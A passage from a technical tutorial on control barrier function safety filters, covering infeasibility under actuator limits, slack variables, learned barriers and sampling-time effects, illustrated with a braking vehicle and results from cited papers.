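Treating all unseen space as occupied is a general way to enforce them. In a static world, a new observation can then change occupied space to free space but not the reverse, so the new margin is at least as large as the old one at every state. By the same argument as for the minimum over obstacles, the exact value can't fall either, and a safe state stays safe after the update. A learned approximation of the value may still fall, so an engineer should compare its values before and after recorded map updates.

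A safety argument that assumes free space stays free fails when obstacles can move, so the certificate also needs an assumption about how fast they move. A vehicle that takes two seconds to stop from 4 m/s travels 4 m while braking. A pedestrian walking toward it at 1.5 m/s covers another 3 m in that time, so the vehicle has to start braking when the pedestrian is 7 m away to stop before contact.

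## Actuator limits and an infeasible safety filter

The braking vehicle can decelerate at no more than 2 m/s². If a barrier constraint requires 3 m/s², no permitted command satisfies it, so the CBF-QP has no solution and is called *infeasible*. The filter then has no command to send, and how the vehicle moves depends on what the software does instead.

### A feasibility test for one constraint

Let the input enter the dynamics linearly, $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, and let each input have symmetric limits, $|u_i|\le\bar u_i$. The barrier then changes at the rate

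$$\dot h=L_fh+L_gh\,u,\qquad L_fh=\nabla h\cdot f(x),\qquad L_gh=\nabla h\cdot g(x).$$

The number $L_fh$ is the rate with all inputs at zero, and the entry $(L_gh)_i$ is what one unit of input $i$ adds to it. To raise $h$ as fast as possible, each input goes to the limit whose sign matches its entry, where it contributes $|(L_gh)_i|\,\bar u_i$. Some permitted input therefore satisfies the barrier condition exactly when

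$$L_fh+\sum_i|(L_gh)_i|\,\bar u_i+\alpha(h)\ \ge\ 0.$$

The first two terms are the Hamiltonian $H$ for a system without disturbance. The test takes one gradient and no optimization.

A designer who wants the vehicle to stay at least one second from the wall might try $h=d-v$, where $v$ is the distance covered in one second. Then $\dot h=-v-u$, so $L_fh=-v$ and $L_gh=-1$, and the test becomes $-v+2+\alpha(h)\ge0$. The table gives the left side of this inequality for four states.

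| Distance and speed | Stopping distance | $h$ | Test with $\alpha(h)=h$ | Test with $\alpha(h)=2h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m, 4 m/s | 4 m (safe) | 1 | −1, infeasible | 0, feasible |
| 3 m, 3 m/s | 2.25 m (safe) | 0 | −1, infeasible | −1, infeasible |
| 10 m, 7 m/s | 12.25 m (lost) | 3 | −2, infeasible | +1, feasible |
| 6 m, 6 m/s | 9 m (lost) | 0 | −4, infeasible | −4, infeasible |

Infeasibility and false safety are therefore different. The program can be infeasible at a state from which full braking would stop the vehicle in time. It can also be feasible at a state from which even full braking can't prevent a collision. For example, at 10 m and 7 m/s with $\alpha(h)=2h$, it requires braking at only 1 m/s², although the collision is already unavoidable.

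A filter that is feasible now can also become infeasible later. At 5 m from the wall and 4 m/s, with $\alpha(h)=2h$, full braking just satisfies the constraint. After half a second of full braking, the vehicle is 3.25 m from the wall at 3 m/s, and the constraint requires 2.5 m/s² of braking, which is more than the brakes can deliver. If the software keeps the brakes fully on, the vehicle still stops 1 m from the wall.

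Raising $\alpha$ does not help on the boundary, where $\alpha(0)=0$ and the test reduces to $v\le2$. The function $d-v$ is therefore a valid barrier only for speeds up to 2 m/s. Between 2 and 4 m/s, its boundary states are safe but the program is infeasible, and above 4 m/s they are false-safe. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) describes the same problem in filters that learn their own gains. Where $\alpha$ is zero, the learned multiplier has no effect, and the constraints may conflict with each other or with the control limits.

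### Barriers that ignore the limits

The function $d-v$ comes from a common method that adds a multiple of the distance's first derivative to the distance, so that braking affects the constraint. Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022) call the result a limit-blind barrier in *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*. It would be valid with unlimited braking force, since a large enough input could always satisfy the constraint.

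*How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) examines this family on a point mass with limited acceleration and no top speed. In the notation of the braking example, the candidates are $kd-v$, and only $k=0$ is valid, which forbids any motion toward the wall. On the boundary of $kd-v$ the test is $v\le2/k$, so $k=0.4$ is also valid for a vehicle that never exceeds 5 m/s. But it requires the vehicle to be at least 10 m from the wall at 4 m/s, two and a half times the stopping distance.

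A neural network can make the same mistake if its training labels include unsafe states in the safe set. In that case, as So and colleagues point out, no valid barrier can satisfy every term of the usual loss, and the network may fit the labels but violate the barrier condition. A labelling error, caused for example by stopping a simulation too early, can therefore later make the safety filter infeasible near the boundary.

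### When the gradient is the problem

Strong actuators don't help where $L_gh$ is zero. Smoothing a kink can cause this, as with the rounded valley in front of the post, but it also happens with simple formulas. Mousavi and colleagues study a barrier that keeps a point mass, with position $p$, velocity $q$ and unlimited acceleration, outside an ellipse in the $(p,q)$ plane:

$$h=p^2-pq+q^2-1.$$

Here $L_gh=2q-p$, which is zero on the line $p=2q$. The system's own motion raises $h$ there at the rate $3q^2$, so the constraint holds without control. If $-pq$ is changed to $+pq$, the input instead has no effect on $\dot h$ along the line $p=-2q$, and at the boundary points on that line $h$ falls at 1 per second whatever the controller does. Mousavi and colleagues prove that for a single ellipsoidal barrier of this kind with unlimited inputs and $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$, the constraint is feasible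 throughout the safe set either for every positive gain $\gamma$ or for none.

A wrong slope has a milder effect. The earlier learned certificate, whose slope at 4 m/s is −1.9 instead of −2, has $H=-0.2$, so its program is infeasible wherever $\gamma h<0.2$. This infeasible strip is 20 cm wide for $\gamma=1$ and 2 cm wide for $\gamma=10$. The larger gain also makes the filter intervene later. With the exact value function, the driver may use full throttle until 12 m from the wall for $\gamma=1$ and until 4.8 m for $\gamma=10$.

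An error in the other direction doesn't show up as infeasibility. With a slope of −2.1, the program has a solution at the boundary, but the resulting braking is only 1.9 m/s².

### Constraints that are feasible only one at a time

Suppose there is also a truck behind the vehicle. The wall constraint requires braking at 1.5 m/s² or harder ($u\le-1.5$), but the truck constraint permits braking at no more than 1 m/s² ($u\ge-1$), so the vehicle can satisfy either constraint but not both.

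*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives a test for such conflicts when inputs are unlimited. Whenever the input cancels in a sum of non-negative multiples of the constraints, the remaining constant must be at least zero. Adding $-u-1.5\ge0$ and $u+1\ge0$ gives $-0.5\ge0$, which is false, so no input satisfies both constraints and stronger brakes would not resolve the conflict.

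Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, measure how close a set of constraints is to conflict. If constraint $\ell$ has the form $a_\ell\cdot u\ge b_\ell$, the margin is

$$m(x)=\max_{u\in U}\ \min_\ell\,(a_\ell\cdot u-b_\ell).$$

Some permitted input satisfies all the constraints if and only if $m\ge0$. In the truck example, the best compromise is $u=-1.25$, which violates both constraints by 0.25 m/s², so $m=-0.25$. Taken alone, the wall constraint has a margin of 0.5 and the truck constraint has a margin of 3.

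In one of their test cases, a drone must stay within 500 m of two radio stations that stand 200 m apart. It is 450 m from each and flying away at about 20 m/s, with acceleration limited to 2 m/s² along each axis. The joint margin is 12 m/s². One half-second step under an ordinary CBF-QP would reduce it to −0.19 m/s², even though each constraint alone would have a margin between 0.15 and 0.34 m/s². The constraints conflict because sideways acceleration that helps with one station hurts with the other. Each separate margin includes the benefit of sideways acceleration, but the drone can't get that benefit for both constraints at once.

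Yang and He's controller acts before the conflict arises. It compares nine commands, ranging from the ordinary filter's output to the command with the largest current margin, and predicts the margin one step after each. It picks the command closest to the filter's output that keeps the predicted margin above a threshold. In the two-station case, the next margin was 1.46 m/s² instead of −0.19.

Another simulation had four drones form a relay chain to a ship near the limit of radio range. The ordinary program became infeasible in all 20 runs, after 32 to 32.5 seconds. The proposed controller first intervened about 1.5 seconds earlier and completed all 20 runs. In an easier version of the task, it never changed a command. The 20 starts were small variations of one scenario. The controller also predicts only one step ahead, so it can't rule out a conflict that becomes unavoidable several steps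 ahead.

Checking a whole region in advance is harder than checking one state, but *From Vertices to Convex Hulls* (2026) gives conditions under which checking the corners is enough. In the simplest case, the input coefficients are constant and the remaining terms are concave in the state. Any interior state is a weighted average of the corners, and averaging feasible corner inputs with the same weights gives an input that satisfies every constraint at that state. For a neural barrier, the input coefficients usually vary with the state, so this argument doesn't apply.

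### What a positive slack means

A penalized slack variable $s$, as noted earlier, ensures that the program always has a solution:

$$\min_{u\in U,\ s\ge0}\ \tfrac12\|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2+\tfrac{\rho}{2}s^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_fh+L_gh\,u+\alpha(h)+s\ge0.$$

A positive slack proves that the chosen input violates the original constraint. It doesn't prove that every permitted input would. Take the exact value function with $\gamma=1$, and put the vehicle 8 m from the wall at 4 m/s. The hard constraint allows coasting but no acceleration. If the driver requests 2 m/s², the program with slack returns

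$$u=\frac{2}{1+4\rho},\qquad s=2u.$$

For $\rho=1$ the vehicle accelerates at 0.4 m/s² with a slack of 0.8, although coasting would have needed no slack. For $\rho=100$ the slack drops to 0.01, but it doesn't reach zero for any finite $\rho$. Replacing the quadratic penalty with the linear penalty $\rho s$ gives exactly zero slack here once $\rho\ge1$, but the required weight depends on the state.

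An engineer can separate the two cases by computing the smallest slack that any permitted input needs:

$$s_{\min}=\max\Big\{0,\ -L_fh-\sum_i|(L_gh)_i|\,\bar u_i-\alpha(h)\Big\}.$$

If $s_{\min}$ is zero, the program reduced the safety margin to stay closer to the driver's command, and a larger penalty would help. If $s_{\min}$ is positive, the hard program is infeasible. Neither result shows whether the state is actually safe. With $h=d-v$ and $\alpha(h)=h$, the safe state at 5 m and 4 m/s needs a slack of 1. With the same $h$ and $\alpha(h)=2h$, the lost state at 10 m and 7 m/s needs no slack.

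Limiting the slack gives a weaker guarantee. If $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$ and the slack never exceeds $\bar s$, then $\dot h\ge-\gamma h-\bar s$. The right side is zero at $h=-\bar s/\gamma$, so a trajectory that starts with $h\ge0$ can't fall below that level. With $\gamma=1$ per second and slack of at most 0.1 m/s, the braking vehicle needs an extra 10 cm. The limit on the slack must also hold at states slightly outside the claimed safe set.

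The filter of Vamsi and colleagues solves an optimization program for how fast each input changes. The limits on the inputs and their rates are hard constraints, and only the barrier constraints have slack. The program had a solution at all 74,590 control steps of a racing test, which confirms that the filter respected the actuator limits. It doesn't confirm that the drone stayed safe, because a solution can use the slack to violate the barrier constraints.

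*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) puts slack on a different constraint. Its filter uses a learned estimate of future interventions to make small corrections early, and it may relax only the constraint based on that estimate. In a collision-avoidance test with 100 starting states, the filter halved the average total intervention. The slack doesn't weaken safety, because the barrier constraint stays hard. For the same reason, it can't make an infeasible problem feasible, and the filter has a solution exactly when an ordinary filter does.

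### Clipping and backup controllers

Another common response is to solve the program without actuator limits and then clip the result. This works well for the braking vehicle. At 5 m and 4 m/s, with $h=d-v$ and $\alpha(h)=h$, the unlimited solution is to brake at 3 m/s² or harder. Clipping reduces this to full braking, which stops the vehicle in time.

With several actuators, clipping a command to the actuator limits can violate a constraint that another command within the limits would meet. Suppose two inputs are each limited to ±1 and the constraint is $2u_1+u_2\ge2.8$. If the nominal command is zero, the smallest correction computed without the limits is $(1.12,\,0.56)$. Clipping it gives $(1,\,0.56)$, which lowers the left side of the constraint to 2.56. The command $(1,\,0.8)$ satisfies both the limits and the constraint, so the optimization that computes the correction should include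 the limits.

A backup controller takes over when the program has no solution. Full braking is a good backup at 5 m and 4 m/s, but at 6 m and 6 m/s it only reduces the impact speed to about 3.5 m/s. The backup controller must therefore take over while the system is still in a state from which the controller can succeed.

*Backup barriers* build this requirement into the filter by restricting it to states from which the backup still works. According to So and colleagues, either the designer must already know a set that the backup controller never leaves, or the filter must simulate the backup over a limited horizon. A short horizon misses later failures, while a long one reduces performance. *SafeSpace* (2026) combines the safe sets of several backup controllers to obtain a larger one. When the combination requires several barriers to hold at once, the result assumes that every state in the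 combined set has a permitted input that satisfies them all.

### Training with the limits included

A more thorough repair is to include the limits in the training loss. Liu and colleagues did this in 2022 by searching for boundary states where no permitted input keeps the barrier from falling. Their algorithm has a critic, which moves hundreds of states along the boundary toward the worst violations, and a learner, which changes the network to reduce them. The critic needs to compare only the extreme inputs at each state. An extra loss term enlarges the claimed safe set.

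The method was tested on a simulated quadcopter balancing a pendulum, a system with ten state variables and four inputs. A rollout succeeded if the system stayed in the claimed set after reaching its boundary.

| Measure | Learned barrier | Hand-designed barrier | Predictive controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary states with a sufficient permitted input | 99.00% | 78.68% | not measured |
| Successful rollouts, three nominal controllers | 99.0–99.6% | 78.7–80.3% | 99.1–99.5% |
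| Volume of the safe set, relative to the learned one | 1 | 54 | 0.08 |

The hand-designed set is 54 times as large, but Liu and colleagues found that its formula places no limit on some angular speeds when the vehicle and pendulum are upright, so the extra size is no advantage. The learned barrier still fails at 1% of its boundary, and its worst violation is far larger than the average one. Liu and colleagues chose this barrier network from five training runs.

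So and colleagues avoided the search for violations by learning the value of a particular policy $\pi$. In the sign convention used here, this is the worst margin that the system meets if it always follows $\pi$:

$$V^\pi(x)=\inf_{t\ge0}c(x^\pi(t)).$$

This value can't fall as the system follows $\pi$, because the worst margin over the rest of the trajectory is at least as large as the worst margin over all of it. The policy's own input therefore satisfies the barrier condition wherever $V^\pi\ge0$, for any $\alpha$. If $\pi$ respects the actuator limits and the exact function is smooth enough for the barrier theorem, that function is always feasible.

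For a vehicle that always brakes at 1 m/s², $V^\pi=d-v^2/2$, which is the cautious barrier from earlier. The CBF-QP built on it may brake at up to 2 m/s², so it can stop in time from more states than the original policy. The method of So and colleagues takes the resulting filter as the new policy, learns its value and repeats.

So and colleagues applied the method to a simulated F-16 with 16 state variables, where it recovered a much larger safe region than the competing methods. For two quadcopters that had to stay in contact and avoid a moving obstacle, two rounds of this process left 90% fewer unsafe starting states than the next best method. But a trained network only approximates $V^\pi$, and they stress that they can't claim a guarantee without verifying the barrier condition. They also used a discount during training, which they gradually removed because the discounted function doesn't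 satisfy the barrier condition exactly.

Manda, Chen and Fazlyab (2024), in *Learning Performance-oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation*, trained directly on the stationary equation with a decay term. For $h\le c$, the loss combines two squared errors:

$$\Big(\min\{c-h,\ H+\gamma h\}\Big)^2+\lambda\Big(\max\{0,\ -H-\gamma h\}\Big)^2.$$

The maximum in $H$ runs over the permitted inputs, so the second term penalizes exactly the states that fail the feasibility test. The first term keeps the safe set from shrinking unnecessarily. The table compares the average violation of the barrier condition with the share of the obstacle-free region that each certificate accepts. The first system is a point mass and the second is an aircraft model with seven state variables.

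| Method | Point mass, violation | Point mass, accepted | Aircraft, violation | Aircraft, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms, with targeted sampling | 0.011 | 62% | 0.081 | 70% |
| First term only | 0.016 | 57% | 0.088 | 71% |
| Barrier violations only | 0.00008 | 0% | 0.0003 | 0.0008% |
| Method of Liu and colleagues | 0.177 | 100% | 0.240 | 58% |
| DeepReach | 0.195 | 98% | 0.500 | 95% |

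Training on barrier violations alone nearly eliminated them, because the resulting certificate accepted almost no states. On the point mass, the last two methods make the opposite error and accept almost every collision-free state, including those moving fast toward an obstacle. The added penalty made little difference on the aircraft, and the average violation of 0.081 means that many states, or a few very bad ones, still lack a sufficient input.

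More recently, Derajić and colleagues used tree search to build actuator limits into the training labels as well, for systems with up to 13 state variables. They give no formal error bound.

### Exact feasibility regions for linear systems

For linear systems with linear safety constraints, Mousavi and colleagues can calculate where the filter has a solution. One of the five constraints in their point-mass example uses the barrier $d-v$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall and $v$ is the speed towards it. Their original design admits a state 3 m from the wall at 2.8 m/s. There, this constraint requires braking at 2.6 m/s², but the actuator limit is 2 m/s², so the filter has no solution. The mass could still stop before the wall, since braking at the limit would stop it in 1.96 m.

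Their analysis also identifies which conflicts a larger gain can remove. With the same gain $\gamma$ for every constraint, each feasibility condition has the form

$$a(x)+\gamma\,s(x)\ge0,\qquad s(x)\ge0.$$

If $s$ is zero and $a$ is negative at some admissible state, no gain makes the filter feasible there. For $d-v$, this happens at 6 m and 6 m/s, where $a=-4$ and $s=0$. At 5 m and 4 m/s, $a=-2$ and $s=1$, so any gain of at least 2 works. Because $a$ and $s$ are linear in the state apart from constants, checking the corners of a bounded admissible region is enough to find the smallest gain that works throughout it.

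The redesign first lowers the maximum approach speed. A separate constraint on distance had allowed speeds up to $v=d$, and halving one of its gains reduces this limit to $v=d/2$. The distance never exceeds 3.5 m, so the approach speed stays at or below 1.75 m/s, where $d-v$ is a valid barrier.

A common gain $\gamma$ of at least $7/19\approx0.37$ then makes the program feasible everywhere in the smaller region. This threshold comes from two constraints that conflict at 3.5 m and 1.75 m/s when the gain is lower. The barrier $d-v$ requires braking of at least $1.75-1.75\gamma$, while a constraint that limits the speed away from the wall allows at most $(13.75\gamma-1.75)/3$. These bounds are equal at $\gamma=7/19$. Mousavi and colleagues chose 0.4 and proved that the filter then has a solution at all times, assuming continuous updates and an exact model.

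They also tested a filter of this kind on a nonlinear aircraft simulation with limits on roll rate, sideslip and sideways load. The filter kept all three within their limits, whereas one that enforced only the first two limits let the load reach 0.00975 g, above its limit of 0.008 g. The proof covers only the linear model used to design the filter.

### Telling infeasibility from solver failure

A solver can also fail on a program that has a solution. This is most likely when the only sufficient commands are close to the actuator limits. A log that records only "no solution" doesn't distinguish this failure from a program that is actually infeasible.

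*Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) solves the CBF-QP in a bounded number of steps when it has one barrier constraint and separate limits for each actuator. The algorithm first applies the feasibility test, extended to unequal upper and lower limits. If the nominal command is within the limits, it then computes the smallest correction, fixes any actuator that would exceed its limit at that limit, and redistributes the remaining correction among the other actuators. In the clipping example, the first pass gives $(1.12,\,0.56)$. The algorithm fixes $u_1$ at 1, and the second pass raises $u_2$ to 0.8. With $n$ actuators, it needs at most $n$ passes.

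A related algorithm also handles nominal commands outside the actuator limits. Clipping such a command to the limits before solving the program would still give a safe command when one exists, but it might not be the safe command closest to the original nominal command.

The solver comparison used 2,560 random problems, many of them at or extremely close to the edge of feasibility. A standard interior-point solver failed on seven of the 1,920 feasible problems, all near that edge. The related algorithm solved all 1,920 and correctly identified the other 640 as infeasible. A standard active-set solver also solved every feasible problem, so the failures aren't common to all general-purpose solvers.

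Rounding errors can still change the sign of a result very close to zero. Autenrieb and colleagues therefore propose checking each command with interval arithmetic, which calculates guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the result. The check can end as verified feasible, verified infeasible or unresolved. If it can't verify the computed command, the filter can test the permitted command that does the most to satisfy the constraint, which sets each actuator to one of its limits. For the braking vehicle, this is full braking.

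Actuators also take time to move. The algorithm accounts for this by limiting each actuator's range at every update to the values it can reach by that update. If the vehicle's braking can increase by at most 5 m/s² per second and updates are 0.1 s apart, a coasting vehicle can brake at only 0.5 m/s² at the next update. The narrower range makes the feasibility test correct for that update, but it doesn't correct the certificate. Building up to full braking takes 0.4 s, so stopping from 4 m/s takes about 4.8 m instead of 4 m. At that speed, a certificate that assumes instant braking is false-safe for distances between 4 m and about 4.8 m.

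In a flight simulation, the filter had to keep an aircraft's angle of attack below 0.24 radians while the pilot's command rose to 0.39. Four control surfaces had limits on position and speed. Without the filter, the angle reached 0.41 radians. With it, all 2,200 optimization programs were feasible and the angle stayed within the limit at every recorded instant.

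## Sampling time, discretization and model error

The switching rule and the barrier condition both assume that the controller can react at every instant. A digital controller reads the state at intervals, computes a command and holds it constant until the next update (a *zero-order hold*). The filter can therefore react too late, and the braking vehicle can hit the wall even with an exact certificate.

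### How much margin one held command can use

Suppose the controller holds an acceleration $u$ for a period $\Delta t$. The vehicle covers $v\Delta t+\tfrac12u\Delta t^2$ metres, and its speed changes to $v+u\Delta t$. Putting both into $V=d-v^2/4$ gives, for a vehicle that is still approaching at the end of the period,

$$V_{\text{next}}=V-\Big(1+\frac u2\Big)\Big(v\,\Delta t+\tfrac12u\,\Delta t^2\Big).$$

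Full braking makes the first bracket zero, so $V$ stays constant. Full acceleration makes it 2:

$$V_{\text{next}}=V-2v\,\Delta t-2\,\Delta t^2.$$

At 4 m/s, one period of full acceleration therefore reduces $V$ by 0.82 m with a 0.1 s period and by 0.08 m with a 0.01 s period. At $V=1$ cm, a switching filter still passes the driver's full throttle. With the longer period, $V$ is −0.81 m at the next update, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at 1.8 m/s even if it brakes fully from then on. With the shorter period, the impact speed is 0.53 m/s. Updating ten times as often only reduces the impact speed to about 30% of its original value, because that speed depends on the square root of the shortfall in braking distance.

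The switching filter needs a threshold of $2v\Delta t+2\Delta t^2$ instead of zero. A constant threshold has to cover the highest speed. With a top speed of 5 m/s and a sampling period of 0.1 s, it must be 1.02 m, although a vehicle at 1 m/s needs only 0.22 m.

### Gain times period

A CBF-QP begins to intervene before the boundary, but it can still overshoot. Take $V=0.1$ m, $v=4$ m/s, $\alpha(h)=20h$ and a period of 0.1 s. The barrier condition is

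$$-4\Big(1+\frac u2\Big)\ \ge\ -20\times0.1=-2,$$

so braking at 1 m/s² satisfies it. But over the next 0.1 s the vehicle covers 0.395 m, and half of that comes off the value:

$$V_{\text{next}}=0.1-0.5\times0.395=-0.0975\text{ m}.$$

The condition held exactly at the moment the filter checked it. One period later the vehicle can no longer stop before the wall.

To see why, let $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$ and suppose the filter chooses the weakest braking that the condition allows. Then $1+u/2=\gamma V/v$, and the value after one period is

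$$V_{\text{next}}=V\Big[1-\gamma\Delta t\Big(1+\frac{u\,\Delta t}{2v}\Big)\Big].$$

The inner bracket is close to 1, so each sampling period multiplies $V$ by roughly $1-\gamma\Delta t$. If the gain times the period, $\gamma\Delta t$, is below 1, $V$ shrinks toward zero. In the example $\gamma\Delta t$ is 2, so $V$ goes from +0.1 m to about −0.1 m in one period.

This limits the gain to about 10 per second when updates are 0.1 s apart. Even that is slightly too high when the vehicle accelerates. With $\gamma=10$ and $V=0.8$ m, the condition permits full throttle at 4 m/s, which lowers $V$ by 0.82 m in one update, to $-0.02$ m.

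### Margins for what changes during the hold

The missing 2 cm come from the change in $\dot V$ while the controller holds the input. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, allow for such changes by adding a margin to the barrier condition. Let $\eta\ge0$ be the fastest rate at which $\dot h$ can fall during one period, and let $\kappa$ be gain times period, with $0<\kappa\le1$. Their least cautious condition, in the sign convention used here, is

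$$\dot h(x_k,u)\ \ge\ -\frac{\kappa}{\Delta t}\,h(x_k)+\tfrac12\,\eta\,\Delta t.$$

The proof integrates twice. After $s$ seconds of the hold,

$$h(s)\ \ge\ h(x_k)+s\,\dot h(x_k,u)-\tfrac12\eta s^2\ \ge\ \Big(1-\frac{\kappa s}{\Delta t}\Big)h(x_k)+\tfrac12\eta\,s(\Delta t-s).$$

Both terms on the right are nonnegative for $s$ between 0 and $\Delta t$, so the state stays in the claimed safe set throughout the period, not only at the updates. This argument assumes that the model is exact and the bound $\eta$ is valid.

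For the braking vehicle, $\dot V$ falls during a hold at the rate $u(1+u/2)$, which is at most 4 m/s², so the margin for a 0.1 s period is 0.2 m/s. When $V=0.1$ m, the speed is 4 m/s and $\kappa=1$, the condition requires braking at 1.6 m/s². $V$ is then +0.02 m at the next sample instead of −0.0975 m.

Breeden and colleagues compared this margin with three cruder ones for a unicycle-like robot avoiding a disc. One, from earlier work, uses an exponential to bound how far the state can move. Another bounds that distance using the state's maximum speed. Both multiply the distance by a Lipschitz constant of the barrier condition. The third searches directly for the largest change in the condition. For each margin, the strip in the table is the part of the safe set that the filter may be unable to enter, measured in the barrier's units.

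| Basis of the margin | Margin at 0.1 s | Smallest strip at 0.1 s | Smallest strip at 0.01 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential bound | $1.3\times10^{50}$ | $1.2\times10^{42}$ | 420 |
| Maximum speed | 570 | 0.54 | 0.054 |
| Largest change in the condition | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.053 |
| Second derivative | 0.13 | 0.013 | 0.00013 |

All four margins come with a safety proof, but the first is useless at this update rate. As the sampling period gets shorter, the strip shrinks with the square of the period for the second-derivative margin, but only in proportion to the period for the two margins above it. In a corridor 0.3 units wide, the robot got through with the second-derivative margin but stopped with the best of the other margins.

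Breeden and colleagues prove that their condition always has a solution for short enough periods if, at every safe state, some permitted input achieves $\dot h\ge-\Gamma h+m$ with a surplus $m>0$. The period must be at most the smaller of $\kappa/\Gamma$ and $2m/\eta$. The exact value function has no surplus at $V=0$, so with the 0.2 m/s margin the program is infeasible in the last 2 cm before the boundary, and the filter needs full braking as a fallback there. A barrier computed for braking at only 1.5 m/s², $d-v^2/3$, has a surplus of $v/3$. This surplus is 1.3 m/s at a speed of 4 m/s, but it shrinks to zero as the vehicle comes to rest.

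With a learned certificate, $\eta$ is the hard part. The one-centimetre ripple from earlier, $0.01\sin(500v)$, has a second derivative of up to 2,500 with respect to speed. At full throttle or full braking, $\dot h$ can then fall at about 10,000 m/s², and the margin for a 0.1 s period grows from 0.2 to about 500 m/s. A ReLU network doesn't meet the assumptions, since its gradient jumps. So a network that looks accurate at the updates may be too rough for any useful proof about the time between them.

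### Discrete-time barrier conditions

An alternative is to predict the next sampled state and constrain the barrier there:

$$h(x_{k+1})\ \ge\ (1-\kappa)\,h(x_k),\qquad 0<\kappa\le1.$$

If this condition holds at every update, $h$ can't become negative at any sampled state. With $\kappa=1$, it rules out braking at 1 m/s² for the overshooting vehicle because the predicted value of $h$ is −0.0975 m. The condition doesn't require a gradient, but it may no longer be linear in the input, so the filter may need more than a quadratic program.

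*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes discrete time as the predominant formulation in learning-based control. One current example, the filter with a learned intervention cost from Autenrieb and colleagues, predicts a quadrotor's motion with Euler steps of 0.15 s, which keep the velocity constant while updating the position. Their proof covers the steps of this model, but not the motion between them or the prediction error. When the vehicle brakes at full throttle, one such step understates the distance it covers by 2.25 cm.

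Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, study how much an approximate prediction matters. They use Runge–Kutta formulas, a family of integration rules that includes Euler's, and prove *practical safety*, which means that for any distance $R$, however small, the sampled states stay within $R$ of the safe set if the sampling period is short enough. The theorem doesn't give that period. In simulations of single and double pendulums, with sampling periods from 0.01 to 0.5 s, the worst distance from the safe set decreased once the period was short enough.

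The examples in Taylor and colleagues' paper include barriers that depend only on position. Braking has no immediate effect on such a barrier, but it does affect it over a full sampling period. Their optimization program has no torque limits, which matters because over 0.1 s an acceleration $u$ changes the distance by only $0.005u$. For a vehicle 50 cm from the wall at 4 m/s, the discrete-time condition with $h=d$ and $\kappa=1$ permits any input. If the vehicle coasts, it is 10 cm away at the next update, and the condition then requires braking at 60 m/s². A discrete-time condition therefore can't replace a certificate that accounts for braking distance.

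### Collisions between samples

Safe values at two consecutive updates don't prove that the motion between them was safe. For example, when the vehicle is 25 cm from the wall and approaching at 1 m/s, $V=0$ and full braking just stops it in time. If the controller updates once per second, using the discrete-time condition with the exact $V$, and the driver wants to coast, the filter applies the weakest braking that gives $V\ge0$ one second later, which is 1.5 m/s². The model predicts that the vehicle will end that second at the wall's surface, backing away at 0.5 m/s. But the predicted path goes 8 cm into the wall before returning to the surface, so the real vehicle hits the wall at 0.5 m/s.

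This error shrinks with the square of the period, to less than 1 mm at 0.1 s. Taylor and colleagues argue that violations between samples can be inconsequential at high sampling rates, which is true here but not for thin obstacles. At 4 m/s and 0.1 s per step, the vehicle moves 40 cm between samples. A post 20 cm thick can fit between two samples with 10 cm to spare on each side, so both sampled margins are +10 cm. Anyone who generates training labels by checking $c$ only at these steps can label a path through the post as safe, and an audit that uses the same steps will confirm the label.

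A bound on speed closes this gap. If $c$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle and the vehicle never moves faster than $\bar v$ during the step, then

$$\min_{0\le s\le\Delta t}c(x(s))\ \ge\ \frac{c(x_k)+c(x_{k+1})-\bar v\,\Delta t}{2}.$$

For the post, the right side is $(0.1+0.1-0.4)/2=-0.1$ m, so the step fails the check. The engineer then has to simulate the step more finely, because a failed check doesn't prove a collision.

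The equivalent repair for a filter is to add a margin to the discrete-time condition. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) adds a constant $\delta$ to the required next value and proves that a large enough $\delta$ keeps the system safe at all times. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) shows a weaker result, that the state stays in a slightly enlarged set if the error from holding the input is small enough. If the original set ends exactly at the wall, the enlarged set extends into the wall, so the designer has to place the original boundary further back.

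### Reachability with held inputs

Instead of correcting a continuous-time certificate, one can compute the safe set for a controller that holds its inputs. Mitchell, Kaynama and colleagues (2013), in *Safety Preserving Control Synthesis for Sampled Data Systems*, treat the held input as an extra state variable that doesn't change during a period. Their method works as follows:

1. For each pair of state and held input, determine whether the motion stays inside the permitted set for one whole period, whatever the disturbance does.
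2. Keep every state for which at least one input passes.
3. Use the result as the new permitted set and repeat, once for each further period.

The last calculation finds the states from which any input is acceptable for one period. For the braking vehicle, these are exactly the approaching states with $V\ge2v\Delta t+2\Delta t^2$, the threshold derived above. In the remaining safe states, the filter allows only inputs that passed step 1.

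How much the safe set itself shrinks depends on whether the best evasive input changes during a sampling period. Mitchell, Chen and Oishi (2012), in *Ensuring Safety of Nonlinear Sampled Data Systems through Reachability*, point out that a double integrator keeps the same optimal braking input until it stops, so holding the input constant between updates makes little difference. The braking vehicle is a double integrator, so its value function is still correct at 0.1 s per update, and only the rule for when to intervene has to change.

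In a modified version of the double integrator, the effect of the input reverses every 0.5 m. At 2 m/s the system crosses each 0.5 m zone in 0.25 s, so a controller with a period of 0.3 s can't switch in time. The safe region shrank markedly as the period rose from 0.1 s to 1 s. A continuous-time certificate for this system would contain false-safe states even if a network reproduced it exactly.

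The repeated calculation is also more cautious than necessary. It requires every state reached during the sampling period to be a safe starting point for a new hold, although the controller updates only at the end of the period. In one example, a point that can steer sideways falls at constant speed through a Y-shaped passage. The method rejects almost all of the Y's upper arms, although parts of them are safe forever.

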